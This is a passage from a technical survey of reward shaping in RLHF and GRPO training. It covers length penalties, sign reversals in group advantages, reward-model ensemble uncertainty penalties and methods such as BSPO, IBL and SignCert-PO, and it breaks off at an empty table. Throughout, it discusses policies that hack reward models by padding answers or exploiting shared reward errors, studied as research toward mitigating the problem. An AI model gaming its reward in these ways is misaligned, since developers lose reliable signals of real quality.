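where μ_S and σ_S are the group's mean and standard deviation of S. The coefficient λ has cancelled, so a tiny penalty produces advantages as large as a heavy one. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives this cancellation for language-model agents trained with an extra reward at each step. As Arora and Zanette warned, the same thing happens when every answer is correct, and *APR* (2026) therefore leaves such groups out of training. Multiplying the reward does not avoid it either: *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the effect for a reward multiplied by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is slightly below 1.

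Subtracting a length penalty from the reward can make accuracy collapse. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus up to 0.3 for length. Accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8% in 40 steps, and the final answers were only a few tokens long. Reducing the maximum penalty to 0.1 did not help. Accuracy rose to 75% when Yu set the advantages to zero in every group whose answers were all right or all wrong. Keeping those groups but not dividing by the standard deviation also prevented the collapse, and accuracy ended at 72%. On the harder MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 0% with the division and reached 67.5% without it.

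Many training systems already discard groups in which every answer has the same result. This filter needs to check correctness, as it does in DAPO's published recipe. If a developer sets it to check the penalised reward instead, groups in which every answer is wrong can pass because the answers differ in length. In the DAPO training code, this change alone lowered Yu's final accuracy from 76% to 16%.

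Yu ran most of the variants only once, and trained small adapters instead of the full model in all the experiments. A penalty that favoured the longest wrong answers caused no collapse. Yu suggests that the danger is greatest when the easiest way to raise the score is to leave out the answer.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reaches a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. The paper trained Qwen3-1.7B with a brevity bonus for correct answers and, in three of the five runs, a length term for wrong ones. All three of those runs collapsed. Even at a weight of 0.01, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 65.8%. But one of the two runs without the length term also collapsed, to 59.6%. The paper's formula also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of the effect its explanation describes.

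Several developers now subtract the group's mean but skip the division. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason that applies to any graded reward. Three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 differ much more in quality than three with 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, but the division gives both groups the same advantages. In that paper's test, training without the division improved faster and reached higher rewards. But skipping the division does not prevent sign reversals, which occur in the table above with mean subtraction alone.

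### Gated penalties

A gate, such as the one in Arora and Zanette's penalty, removes the length signal from groups where every answer fails, but correct answers can still get negative advantages. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers, where a strong length penalty reduces the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The group's average reward is 0.255, so the longest correct answer's advantage falls from +1 to about −0.2.

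A weak length penalty can push a correct answer's reward below the group's average only on easy prompts. If every correct answer earns at least 0.8, the average must exceed 0.8 before any correct answer falls below it, so more than 80% of the answers must be correct.

The remedy in *DRPO* is to compare the lengths of correct answers only with each other. Training raises the probability of all the correct answers, with weights proportional to

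exp( (1 − |y|/C)/λ )

where C is the maximum length. A long correct answer gets a smaller weight but never a negative one. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote answers 77% shorter and lost 1.1% in performance, while the next-best method lost 4.3% for a reduction of 68%.

A gate also needs a clear boundary between success and failure, which a reward model's score does not provide. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a run that used the group's mean reward as the boundary and penalised long answers at or below it. The penalty started at 32,768 tokens and reached at most 0.25 points. This avoids directly penalising answers with above-average rewards, but it does not shorten them either.

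### Multiplying the reward: GR³

Group relative reward rescaling (GR³), by Li, Lou and colleagues, replaces the gate with a factor that works for graded rewards:

R/(1 + α|y|/ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is the average length in the group and α sets the strength. An answer with zero reward still gets zero, however short it is. At α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60%.

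With S standing for this factor, the difference from an additive penalty appears when we subtract the group's mean:

- additive: (R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)
- multiplicative: μ_S(R − μ_R) + R(S − μ_S) − Cov(R,S)

The additive form gives length the same weight in every answer, whereas the multiplicative form weights it by the answer's reward. For 0/1 rewards, the multiplicative form is identical to a gate that applies the length term only to answers with a reward of 1.

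This weighting has little effect when all the rewards are similar and far from zero. In the four-answer example, R varies only between 0.74 and 0.80, so the multiplicative form behaves almost like a subtraction. If we lower all four rewards by 0.7, their differences stay the same, but the same length factor now leaves the best answer at +0.023 and the worst at −0.025. The result depends on where zero lies, which is arbitrary for Bradley–Terry rewards. Negative rewards are a worse problem, because shrinking a negative number towards zero raises it, which favours long answers. Li and colleagues therefore compare each score with that of a reference answer and convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

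They choose α by requiring that an answer with the group's highest reward, R_max, and average length should not have a negative advantage:

R_max/(1 + α) ≥ average rescaled reward in the group

In a short trial at the start of training, they measure how often this holds for several values of α and keep the largest value for which it holds in at least 99.9% of groups.

This condition protects a typical good answer but not all good answers. In the four-answer example, the signs reverse at about α = 0.07 because the best answer is much longer than average, yet the condition still holds at α = 0.6. Li and colleagues show that no value of α can protect all the top answers when nearly every answer has the highest reward. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so some of the longer answers must have negative advantages. When every answer has the highest reward, even the weaker condition fails unless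 all the lengths are equal, so Li and colleagues discard those groups.

They compared GR³ with GRPO without a length term on mathematics, programming and chat. The table gives scores and average tokens.

| Test and model | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 1.5B (800 steps) | 30.0, 16,531 | 41.0, 12,885 | 44.0, 8,760 |
| AIME 2024, 7B | 52.4, 13,213 | 57.1, 11,079 | 60.1, 7,923 |
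| LiveCodeBench, 7B | 37.7, 11,496 | 42.4, 10,956 | 41.6, 7,504 |
| Arena-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 77.2, 1,171 | 90.6, 2,343 | 92.8, 1,178 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B | 50.2, 778 | 53.5, 1,670 | 55.8, 765 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B | 40.1, 737 | 33.9, 1,993 | 44.1, 859 |

The chat results are impressive because GR³ kept answers close to their original length, while ordinary GRPO at least doubled it. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length, and on them the 4-billion-parameter model did worse after GRPO than before training. The Arena-Hard scores are not adjusted, and judges tend to prefer longer answers, but GR³ still matched or beat GRPO there.

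GR³ can also penalise length too strongly. For the 1.5B model, α = 1 cut AIME answers to 6,316 tokens, but the score was only 34.9, compared with 45.2 at α = 0.33. Reducing α further to 0.1 made answers longer without improving the score.

In the same paper, additive penalties without a gate quickly shortened the answers and reduced the task reward at every λ tried. Dividing by the standard deviation probably contributed, since lowering λ has no effect in groups where only length differs. Models have trained successfully with other additive penalties, such as the exact-length penalty in L1 and the DAPO penalty near the maximum length.

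Li and colleagues also tried to extend a gate to chat by applying the penalty only above a reward threshold. At every threshold they tested, the policy earned less reward than with ordinary GRPO, and its answers became shorter than the starting model's. They blame the sudden change in reward at the threshold.

They give a similar explanation for the poor MATH-500 results they got with Arora and Zanette's penalty. That penalty divides by the standard deviation of length. On easy prompts, the standard deviation shrinks as the answers become alike, until a few extra tokens are penalised as much as hundreds would be on a hard prompt. Dividing by the average length avoids this.

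A smaller independent experiment also favours multiplication. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions in short videos, with a graded reward for matching human labels. The policy learned to list many emotion words because the reward did not penalise extra guesses. Multiplying the reward by a factor that fell once the list was longer than the human one stopped this. All three versions of the factor worked, and scores fell only from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1, although the strictest version also made the reward decline during training. This task is easier than chat because the human labels show how long each answer should be.

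### Adding to a graded reward: GRLC

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained a released model with an additive method called group relative length control (GRLC). A judging model compared pairs of answers and scored each answer from 1 to 5. Without length control, answers grew quickly, mostly in the chain of thought, which the judge was not shown. NVIDIA therefore regards the growth as extra reasoning that chat prompts rarely need, not as reward hacking.

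GRLC scores the chain of thought and the final answer separately. For each part it computes

w = 1 − (ℓ − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

where ℓ is the length of that part, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest in the group. It then subtracts the group's average w and adds 0.5 times the result to the reward. An answer that is the shortest in both parts gains a full point over one that is the longest in both.

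There is also a gated bonus. The answer with the shortest chain of thought gets another 0.5 if its original score is at or above the group's 80th percentile, and the same rule applies to the shortest final answer. The gate uses a rank within the group, so it needs no fixed definition of success. But the main length term applies to every answer, including poor ones, so it can reverse signs just as the subtraction in the four-answer example does.

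NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during a training run with no loss of accuracy, but this was not a controlled comparison with other methods.

### A bonus after the advantage: QGLAS

If a developer computes the advantages from quality alone and adds the length term afterwards, length cannot affect the group's mean or standard deviation. *ExTra* (2026) uses this order for a bonus that rewards novel solutions:

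(R − μ_R)/σ_R + γb

where b is the novelty of a correct solution, between 0 and 1. The coefficient γ then has a constant meaning, since it is the extra advantage that the most novel solution receives over the least novel one.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi et al., 2026) applies the idea to length. Its method, quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS), gives a bonus only to answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such answers. It leaves all other advantages unchanged, so no advantage can change sign.

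The bonus is λ_g h. For an eligible answer,

h = min( (L − |y|)/L, 0.5 )/0.5

where L is the average length of the answers with a positive advantage. An answer 10% shorter than L gets h = 0.2, and one at most half as long as L gets 1. The strength λ_g differs between groups:

λ_g = s_all [ β_min + (β_max − β_min)(1 − s₊/s_all) ]

Here s_all is the highest reward in the group minus the 25th percentile, and s₊ is the range of rewards among the answers with a positive advantage. Their ratio is capped at 1. The bonus is therefore larger when the good answers are about equally good than when one is clearly better.

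In the four-answer example, only the answers with rewards of 0.80 and 0.78 have positive advantages, and their average length is 300 tokens. With the main settings (β_min = 0.3 and β_max = 0.6), λ_g is 0.021 and the 200-token answer gets a bonus of 0.014. Its advantage rises from +0.010 to +0.024, while the best answer's advantage stays at +0.030 and the advantages of the two poorer answers stay negative.

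Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with GR³ and GRLC using the same prompts, reward model and 1,000 training steps. The scores are averages over an instruction-following test (IFBench), difficult user prompts and creative writing. The last column gives the share of the improvement from ordinary training that remained after adding length control.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: score, tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: score, tokens | Improvement kept |
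|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5, 3,792 | 43.0, 6,571 | – |
| No length term | 32.0, 4,207 | 60.3, 7,199 | 100% |
| GR³ | 29.2, 2,824 | 55.1, 4,780 | 75.5%, 70.2% |
| GRLC | 29.1, 2,877 | 54.8, 4,935 | 74.9%, 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 32.3, 2,845 | 60.0, 4,904 | 102.0%, 98.4% |

All three methods cut length by about a third, but only QGLAS kept almost all of the improvement. On Qwen3-4B, it beat GR³ by 2.0 to 4.1 points in each of three runs with different seeds. It also beat both alternatives with a second judging model and after a correction for length. The results for GLM-4.7-Flash come from one run per method.

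Training GLM-4.7-Flash without a length term lowered its IFBench score from 53.0 to 40.1, a loss that is not visible in the averages. The QGLAS policy scored 39.0. QGLAS largely preserved the effects of the original reward, including this loss.

### How much do sign reversals matter?

Weng and colleagues measured how often GR³ reverses the sign of an advantage by applying it, with α = 0.3, to stored groups of answers scored by a reward model and by two kinds of judging model. On average, 11.73% of the advantages changed sign. When they converted the same scores to zeros and ones in four different ways, the average was 0.30%.

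Much of this difference arises because, with 0/1 rewards, a failed answer stays at zero and can never rise above the group's average, so the advantage can change sign only for a long success in a mostly successful group. The comparison shows that a method that is safe for checkable answers can behave differently with graded rewards, but not how often GR³ reverses signs at other strengths.

They also tried three corrections during training. When GR³ reversed the sign of an advantage, they set the advantage to zero, flipped its sign back, or restored its original value. The resulting policies kept 87%, 84% and 80% of the improvement, respectively, compared with 75.5% for unmodified GR³ at a similar length. Reversals seem to cause some of the damage, but even the best correction closed less than half of the gap to QGLAS. The ranking of the three corrections is uncertain because this measure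 typically varies by four or five percentage points between seeds.

Preserving every sign is not enough to keep the full improvement either. A version of QGLAS with a constant λ_g also never reverses a sign, but it kept only 82% of the improvement. When Weng and colleagues kept λ_g varying but let answers with negative advantages receive the bonus, QGLAS kept 75%.

### Why the results for GR³ differ

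Li and colleagues found that GR³ matched or beat ordinary GRPO on chat with about half the tokens, but Weng and colleagues found that it lost a quarter or more of the improvement. Each group proposed its own method and ran the alternatives itself. Several differences between their set-ups could explain the disagreement.

Li and colleagues set the coefficient α to 0.33 for mathematics and programming but only 0.00133 for chat. Weng and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 0.6 on chat and used 0.3 in their main comparison, more than 200 times Li and colleagues' chat value. Every value they tried still followed the published rule, satisfying its condition in at least 99.9% of groups.

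The same rule can give such different values because the effect of α depends on how far apart the rewards are. In the four-answer example, α = 0.00133 changes almost nothing. But if the rewards were 0.9980, 0.9978, 0.9976 and 0.9974, it would reverse the signs for the best and worst answers. Rewards could bunch together near 1 if a trained policy nearly always beats the fixed reference answer that Li and colleagues use. Weng and colleagues instead compared each score with the group's median and softened the conversion, which keeps the rewards further apart. Li and colleagues also divided by the standard deviation, which amplifies small differences, while Weng and colleagues did not. The two values of α are therefore not directly comparable, and 0.3 is not necessarily a mistake.

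GR³ also affected length differently in the two studies. In the chat experiments by Li and colleagues, it mostly prevented growth, keeping answers near or slightly above their original length. In the main comparison by Weng and colleagues, it made Qwen3-4B's outputs a quarter shorter than before training, counting the chain of thought. At α = 0.1, GR³ shortened outputs by only 8% and kept 94% of the improvement. QGLAS still did better at a similar length, keeping about 110%, but the gap was smaller.

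The same question about scale applies to the GRLC comparison. NVIDIA applied a coefficient of 0.5 to scores from 1 to 5, while Weng and colleagues used 0.2 with rewards between 0 and 1. Weng and colleagues' penalty was stronger relative to the full range, though the spread of rewards within each group matters more. They tested five strengths, and GRLC did worse than QGLAS at comparable lengths throughout.

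On present evidence, QGLAS is the better choice for shortening chat answers when the developer trusts the reward. An advantage-level bonus is less suitable for correcting a reward model that overrates length, because it preserves the positive advantage of a padded answer. Weng and colleagues accept this limitation and treat a faulty reward as a separate problem. Their length-corrected scores suggest that this problem matters in practice. On the difficult prompts, the correction lowered the score of the policy trained without a length term from 21.0 to 16.6, so part of its apparent improvement came from length.

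Nobody has yet compared GR³ and QGLAS with the reward conversion and normalisation that Li and colleagues used. Weng and colleagues also did not test QGLAS on tasks with 0/1 rewards. On those tasks, QGLAS would have no effect on prompts that the policy always answers correctly, because every answer would have an advantage of zero and none would qualify for a bonus. Long reasoning is most likely to be redundant on these prompts.

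## Penalties for reward-model uncertainty and unfamiliar outputs

A length penalty corrects a known bias, but reward models also make errors that nobody has identified, especially on answers unlike their training data. Some auxiliary terms therefore lower the reward wherever the reward model seems likely to be wrong, an approach known as pessimism. If u(x,y) measures the reward model's uncertainty about an answer, the penalised reward is r(x,y) − λu(x,y), and the optimal policy follows from the same formula as for a length penalty.

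Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that a bad answer may be improbable under both the policy and the reference policy. The log-ratio for that answer is then close to zero or even negative. If the answer turns up in training and the reward model overrates it, the KL penalty does little to offset the error.

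### Ensembles of reward models

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, with no sign of how reliable that score is. To estimate reliability, a developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and score every answer with all of them. Their scores should be similar where the comparisons provide enough information to determine them, and may differ where the models have to extrapolate.

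Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied three ways to combine the reward models' scores. The first takes the mean. The second, worst-case optimisation, takes the minimum. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, takes the mean minus λ times the variance.

The table applies these rules to four invented answers to the same prompt. The plain and novel answers are good. The other two are bad. One exploits an error shared by three of the four reward models, and the other exploits an error shared by all four.

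| Answer | Four scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 1 | Variance penalty, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Novel, good | 1.0, 1.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| Fools three models | 0.2, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | −0.54 |
| Fools all four | 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.58 |

The mean ranks the answer that three of the four models overrate above the plain good one. The minimum and both variance penalties reverse that order. At λ = 4, the penalty also pushes the novel answer below the plain one, because the models give it different scores. The answer that all four models overrate ranks first under every rule.

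Coste and colleagues reported that using the minimum reward across an ensemble, or penalising variance between its members, reduced reward hacking as measured by a gold reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) confirmed that ensembles help in both best-of-n sampling and PPO, but found that policies still exploited features that every member overrated. To make the members less alike, they pretrained a separate language model for each one, using different random seeds in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They also found that the minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

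### Cheaper ensembles with LoRA

Zhai and colleagues reduced the computing resources needed for an ensemble by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each large weight matrix. Their five reward models share one frozen language model and differ only in these added matrices. Training updated 1.25% of the parameters in Llama2-7B and 4.53% in the much smaller OPT-350M.

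Ensemble members that share so much tend to make the same predictions. Zhai and colleagues therefore stacked one of the thin matrices from each member into a single matrix and added a term to the reward-model loss that favours a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the stacked matrix's overall size. This norm is larger when the members' matrices point in different directions. Without the term, the ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly as the policy moved away from the reference, after which it barely differed between good answers and over-optimised ones. Adding the term kept uncertainty rising as optimisation continued.

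The penalised reward is

r̄ − λ(u − ū)

where r̄ is the mean score, u is the standard deviation of the five scores and ū is the average uncertainty of all answers seen so far. Subtracting ū keeps the rewards centred but does not change which answers the penalty favours. A separate loss applies the KL penalty.

In the summarisation experiments, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy that maximised only the ensemble's mean still clearly over-optimised. Adding the uncertainty penalty prevented the decline in gold score across four seeds and lowered the proxy score. The full method also beat ordinary KL-penalised RLHF on summarisation and on dialogue with Llama2-7B, but that comparison changed the reward model as well as the penalty. The dialogue experiment also judged the policy with a 3-billion-parameter gold model, which was smaller than the 7-billion-parameter reward model used in training.

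### Setting the penalty from the KL coefficient

The size of λ in these methods is a matter of trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value from a worst-case argument. Suppose that the reward for an answer is uncertain, with distribution p(r). An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

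min over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p)

The solution resembles the derivation of the optimal policy. Writing r as −β log exp(−r/β) and merging the logarithms turns the total into

β KL(Q‖Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)], where Q*(r) ∝ p(r) exp(−r/β)

The KL term is zero at Q = Q*, which leaves the effective reward

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Expanding this in powers of 1/β gives

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + further terms

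If p is a normal distribution, the further terms are zero and the variance penalty is exact, with λ = 1/(2β). r̃ approaches the ensemble's mean score as β grows and its lowest score as β shrinks towards zero. The three rules that Coste and colleagues studied are therefore all limits or approximations of one formula.

The link between λ and β makes the penalty very sensitive to β. With a normal distribution, the optimal policy is proportional to

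π_ref(y|x) exp( mean/β − variance/(2β²) )

Suppose an uncertain answer has a mean reward one point higher than a certain answer's, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. At β = 0.5, the uncertain answer is 4.5 times as likely as the certain one. At β = 0.1, it is one-twelfth as likely, because the uncertainty penalty has grown 25-fold and the reward's effect only fivefold.

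The variance formula is also less accurate when β is small. At λ = 4, which corresponds to β = 0.125, it gives −0.54 for the answer in the table that fools three models, although no model scored that answer below 0.2. The exact formula gives 0.37, and it still ranks the novel answer above the plain one, at 1.15 against 0.98. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. For distributions with a heavy lower tail, they suggest penalties based on quantiles instead, because the exact effective reward can be minus infinity.

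The derivation does not prove that 1/(2β) is the right strength, because Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's coefficient equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity, while noting that the two have different roles. They also show that a Bayesian derivation leads to β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain answers. Averaging the ordinary objective over the uncertainty would give the mean reward. The argument for pessimism is therefore that optimisation selects answers whose scores are too high. The paper is purely theoretical, and it illustrates the formulas on one invented ensemble of ten models but trains no policy with them.

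### Penalising unfamiliar tokens

A developer can check whether an answer resembles the training data of a single reward model, instead of checking whether several reward models agree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* does this token by token. Its reward model keeps the next-token prediction layer and learns to predict the text of its preference data while it learns to score answers. A token counts as unsupported if this model gives it a probability below 1 in 10,000.

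The penalty changes the training targets of the value model, which PPO uses to compute advantages. After an unsupported token, the target is a fixed low number (−15 in the main experiments) whatever score the finished answer receives, which lowers the advantages of tokens that lead to unsupported ones. In theory, the values of supported tokens stay correct once the policy stops using unsupported ones, so training can find the best policy among those that use only supported tokens. An ordinary uncertainty penalty also changes the scores of familiar answers.

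The test for unsupported tokens identifies answers that the reward model scores less reliably. In three PPO runs, a proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of comparisons involving supported answers, but on only 58–62% of those involving unsupported answers. Unsupported answers became more common as training progressed.

The main experiments trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the proxies' data and scored the results. With all three proxies, the method, called BSPO, reached a higher gold score than PPO with a KL penalty and than ensembles of four models using the minimum or the variance penalty. Its results changed little when the fixed low value ranged from −10 to −25.

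A more realistic test used a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. After 158 steps, the BSPO policy beat the starting model 62% of the time, compared with 52% for a policy trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models and 47% for plain PPO. The test did not include PPO with a KL penalty.

### The energy-loss penalty

Other researchers look for signs of reward hacking inside the policy's network. Each layer of a language model receives a vector for each token and outputs a modified vector. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2025) defines a vector's energy as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A layer's energy loss is the energy of its input minus that of its output, averaged over the tokens of an answer.

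In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the final layer's energy loss rose during PPO training. It was highest for answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking, for example because they were repetitive, off-topic or overcautious. Miao and colleagues therefore changed the reward to

r(x,y) − η|ΔE − ΔE₀|

where ΔE is the policy's energy loss, ΔE₀ is that of the starting model on the same prompt, and η sets the strength. Many different answers can have the same energy loss, so the penalty leaves the policy more freedom than a limit on token probabilities. Unlike an ensemble penalty, it depends on the policy's weights, so the penalty for a given answer can change during training.

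On AlpacaFarm's general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to KL-penalised ones in 41–51% of comparisons, preferred the KL-penalised ones in 17–26%, and judged the rest ties. For Llama3-8B, the policy won at least 51% of comparisons and lost at most 20% against policies trained with each of five KL coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.5. Two human annotators gave similar results, with 49% wins and 19% losses. But on prompts that test harmlessness, the Mistral policy had little advantage, winning 36% and losing 34%.

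The theoretical explanation is less convincing. Miao and colleagues argue that a large energy loss limits how much an answer can depend on the prompt, because the mutual information between prompt and answer is at most

E[(ΔE + α)²]/(2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

where σ is a positive constant. But they define α as minus the average energy loss, so the expectation is simply the variance of the energy loss. If energy loss rose by the same amount on every prompt, the bound would not change. The better evidence is their measurement that answers with very high energy loss did depend less on their prompts.

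### Distance inside the reward model

Reward hacking can also show up in the reward model's internal representation of an answer. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model called InfoRM that uses an information bottleneck, which means it compresses each prompt and answer into a vector s before scoring the answer. The training loss favours vectors that predict people's preferences and penalises any other information they carry.

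Answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay far from the starting model's answers in this compressed space. The penalty, information bottleneck latent regularisation (IBL), subtracts γ times the distance

√( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

from the reward, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the starting model's answers. This Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to the usual variation in that direction. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, an answer that differs from the mean by 0.5 in both is 0.5 standard deviations away in one direction and 5 in the other, for a total distance of about 5.02. Ordinary Euclidean distance would treat the two differences as equal, and it did not separate hacked answers clearly.

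The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred policies trained with IBL to those trained with a KL penalty or no penalty. All used InfoRM as the reward model. Each cell gives wins, then losses.

| Policy | Helpfulness, against KL | Harmlessness, against KL | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57%, 13% | 30%, 24% | 28%, 24% | 39%, 16% |
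| Llama3-8B | 62%, 17% | 32%, 26% | 26%, 21% | 44%, 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 51%, 16% | 33%, 27% | 32%, 19% | 42%, 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51%, 17% | 32%, 28% | 32%, 28% | 35%, 20% |

On helpfulness prompts, IBL easily beat the KL penalty but was only slightly better than no penalty, so most of its advantage over KL probably came from the KL penalty limiting the policy's improvement. On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still allowed some hacking, IBL was clearly better than no penalty but beat the KL penalty by only four to six percentage points.

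The distance penalty depends on the special reward model. Miao and colleagues did not find the same pattern of outliers in standard reward models, so a developer cannot simply add the penalty to an existing one.

### Advantages that could easily change sign

If an error in the reward model gives an answer's advantage the wrong sign, group-relative training reinforces a bad answer or discourages a good one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage.

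Most reward models compute the score as w·h + b, where h is a vector of features from the network's last layer and w and b are learned weights. In a group of answers with average features h̄, answer j has the advantage

A_j = w·(h_j − h̄)

Changing w by a vector of length τ changes this advantage by at most τ‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change in w that can reverse the sign is therefore

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

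SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of error the developer wants to guard against. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, and their features are 2 and 10 units from the group's average. Dividing each advantage by this distance gives Δ_j values of 0.25 and 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5.

The method therefore reverses some advantages and shrinks others. The developer sets ε so that a chosen share of each batch falls below it (40% in one set of experiments). The rule also reverses some negative advantages, so an unusual answer that scores slightly below average gets a positive advantage, which no simple penalty on unfamiliar answers would give it.

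Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with the variance penalty applied to an ensemble of three reward models, BSPO, and AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from one reward model's features and its training data. The baseline was group-relative training without division by the standard deviation. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat reference answers, according to the gold model. The first four columns are for summaries of Reddit posts.

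| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Baseline | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
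| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, although its lead was small for the 3-billion-parameter policies. The ensemble did worse than the baseline in all four summarisation settings but better in both AlpacaFarm settings. BSPO had the best result for one model but fell far below the baseline for the two larger summarisation policies. Some of these figures come from a single run. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, which a developer without a reliable judge could not do.

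With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO's final gold score was higher than the baseline's peak, so stopping the baseline early would not have matched it. The benefit shrank as the reward model's training data grew. The KL penalty was still necessary, since the gold score collapsed at β = 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO.

### Shared errors, caution and cost

Uncertainty penalties are least useful against biases that are common in the preference data. If every member of an ensemble gives long answers higher scores, for example, the scores agree and the penalty stays small. In the BSPO experiments, the policy trained with an ensemble's variance penalty wrote answers close to the maximum length, as plain PPO did. BSPO has the same limitation in principle, because it relies on the reward model's scores wherever the text is familiar. The BSPO paper states that the method assumes a well-trained reward model,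 and that prompts unlike those in the preference data may have no familiar answers.

Pessimism can also penalise good answers because they are unfamiliar. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may be too strong for high-quality answers just outside the familiar range, which they suggest may limit exploration. A token-level test such as BSPO's could reject a rare but correct technical term. The energy-loss penalty and IBL measure departure from the starting model, so they may penalise a policy for learning a better way to answer, even if the reward model scores it correctly. These penalties therefore suit cases where avoiding bad answers matters more than finding exceptional ones.

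Full ensembles multiply the compute and memory needed to train, store and run the reward model. Ono and colleagues avoided this by using three smaller models with about the same total size as one ordinary reward model, which left the time per training step almost unchanged. Using smaller models may have weakened the ensemble, but larger ones did not improve its result for Pythia 1B. BSPO took 25–32% longer per step than the baseline in their tests, and AdvPO took 45–53% longer. SignCert-PO added almost no time because it uses features the reward model already computes.

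## Extra losses on the policy itself

A developer can leave the reward unchanged and add a loss on something else, such as the policy's predictions on other text, the spread of its probabilities or the gradient of its training objective. Most of these losses keep training stable or protect abilities that the reward does not measure. Some also reduce reward hacking, though few target a known fault in the reward.

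### The pretraining loss in InstructGPT

To undo the losses that RLHF had caused on standard benchmarks, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT, which is based on GPT-3, to maximise

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

where z is text drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. They set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. For every answer that the policy generated, the training program also processed eight pretraining examples, which doubled the training time.

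The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
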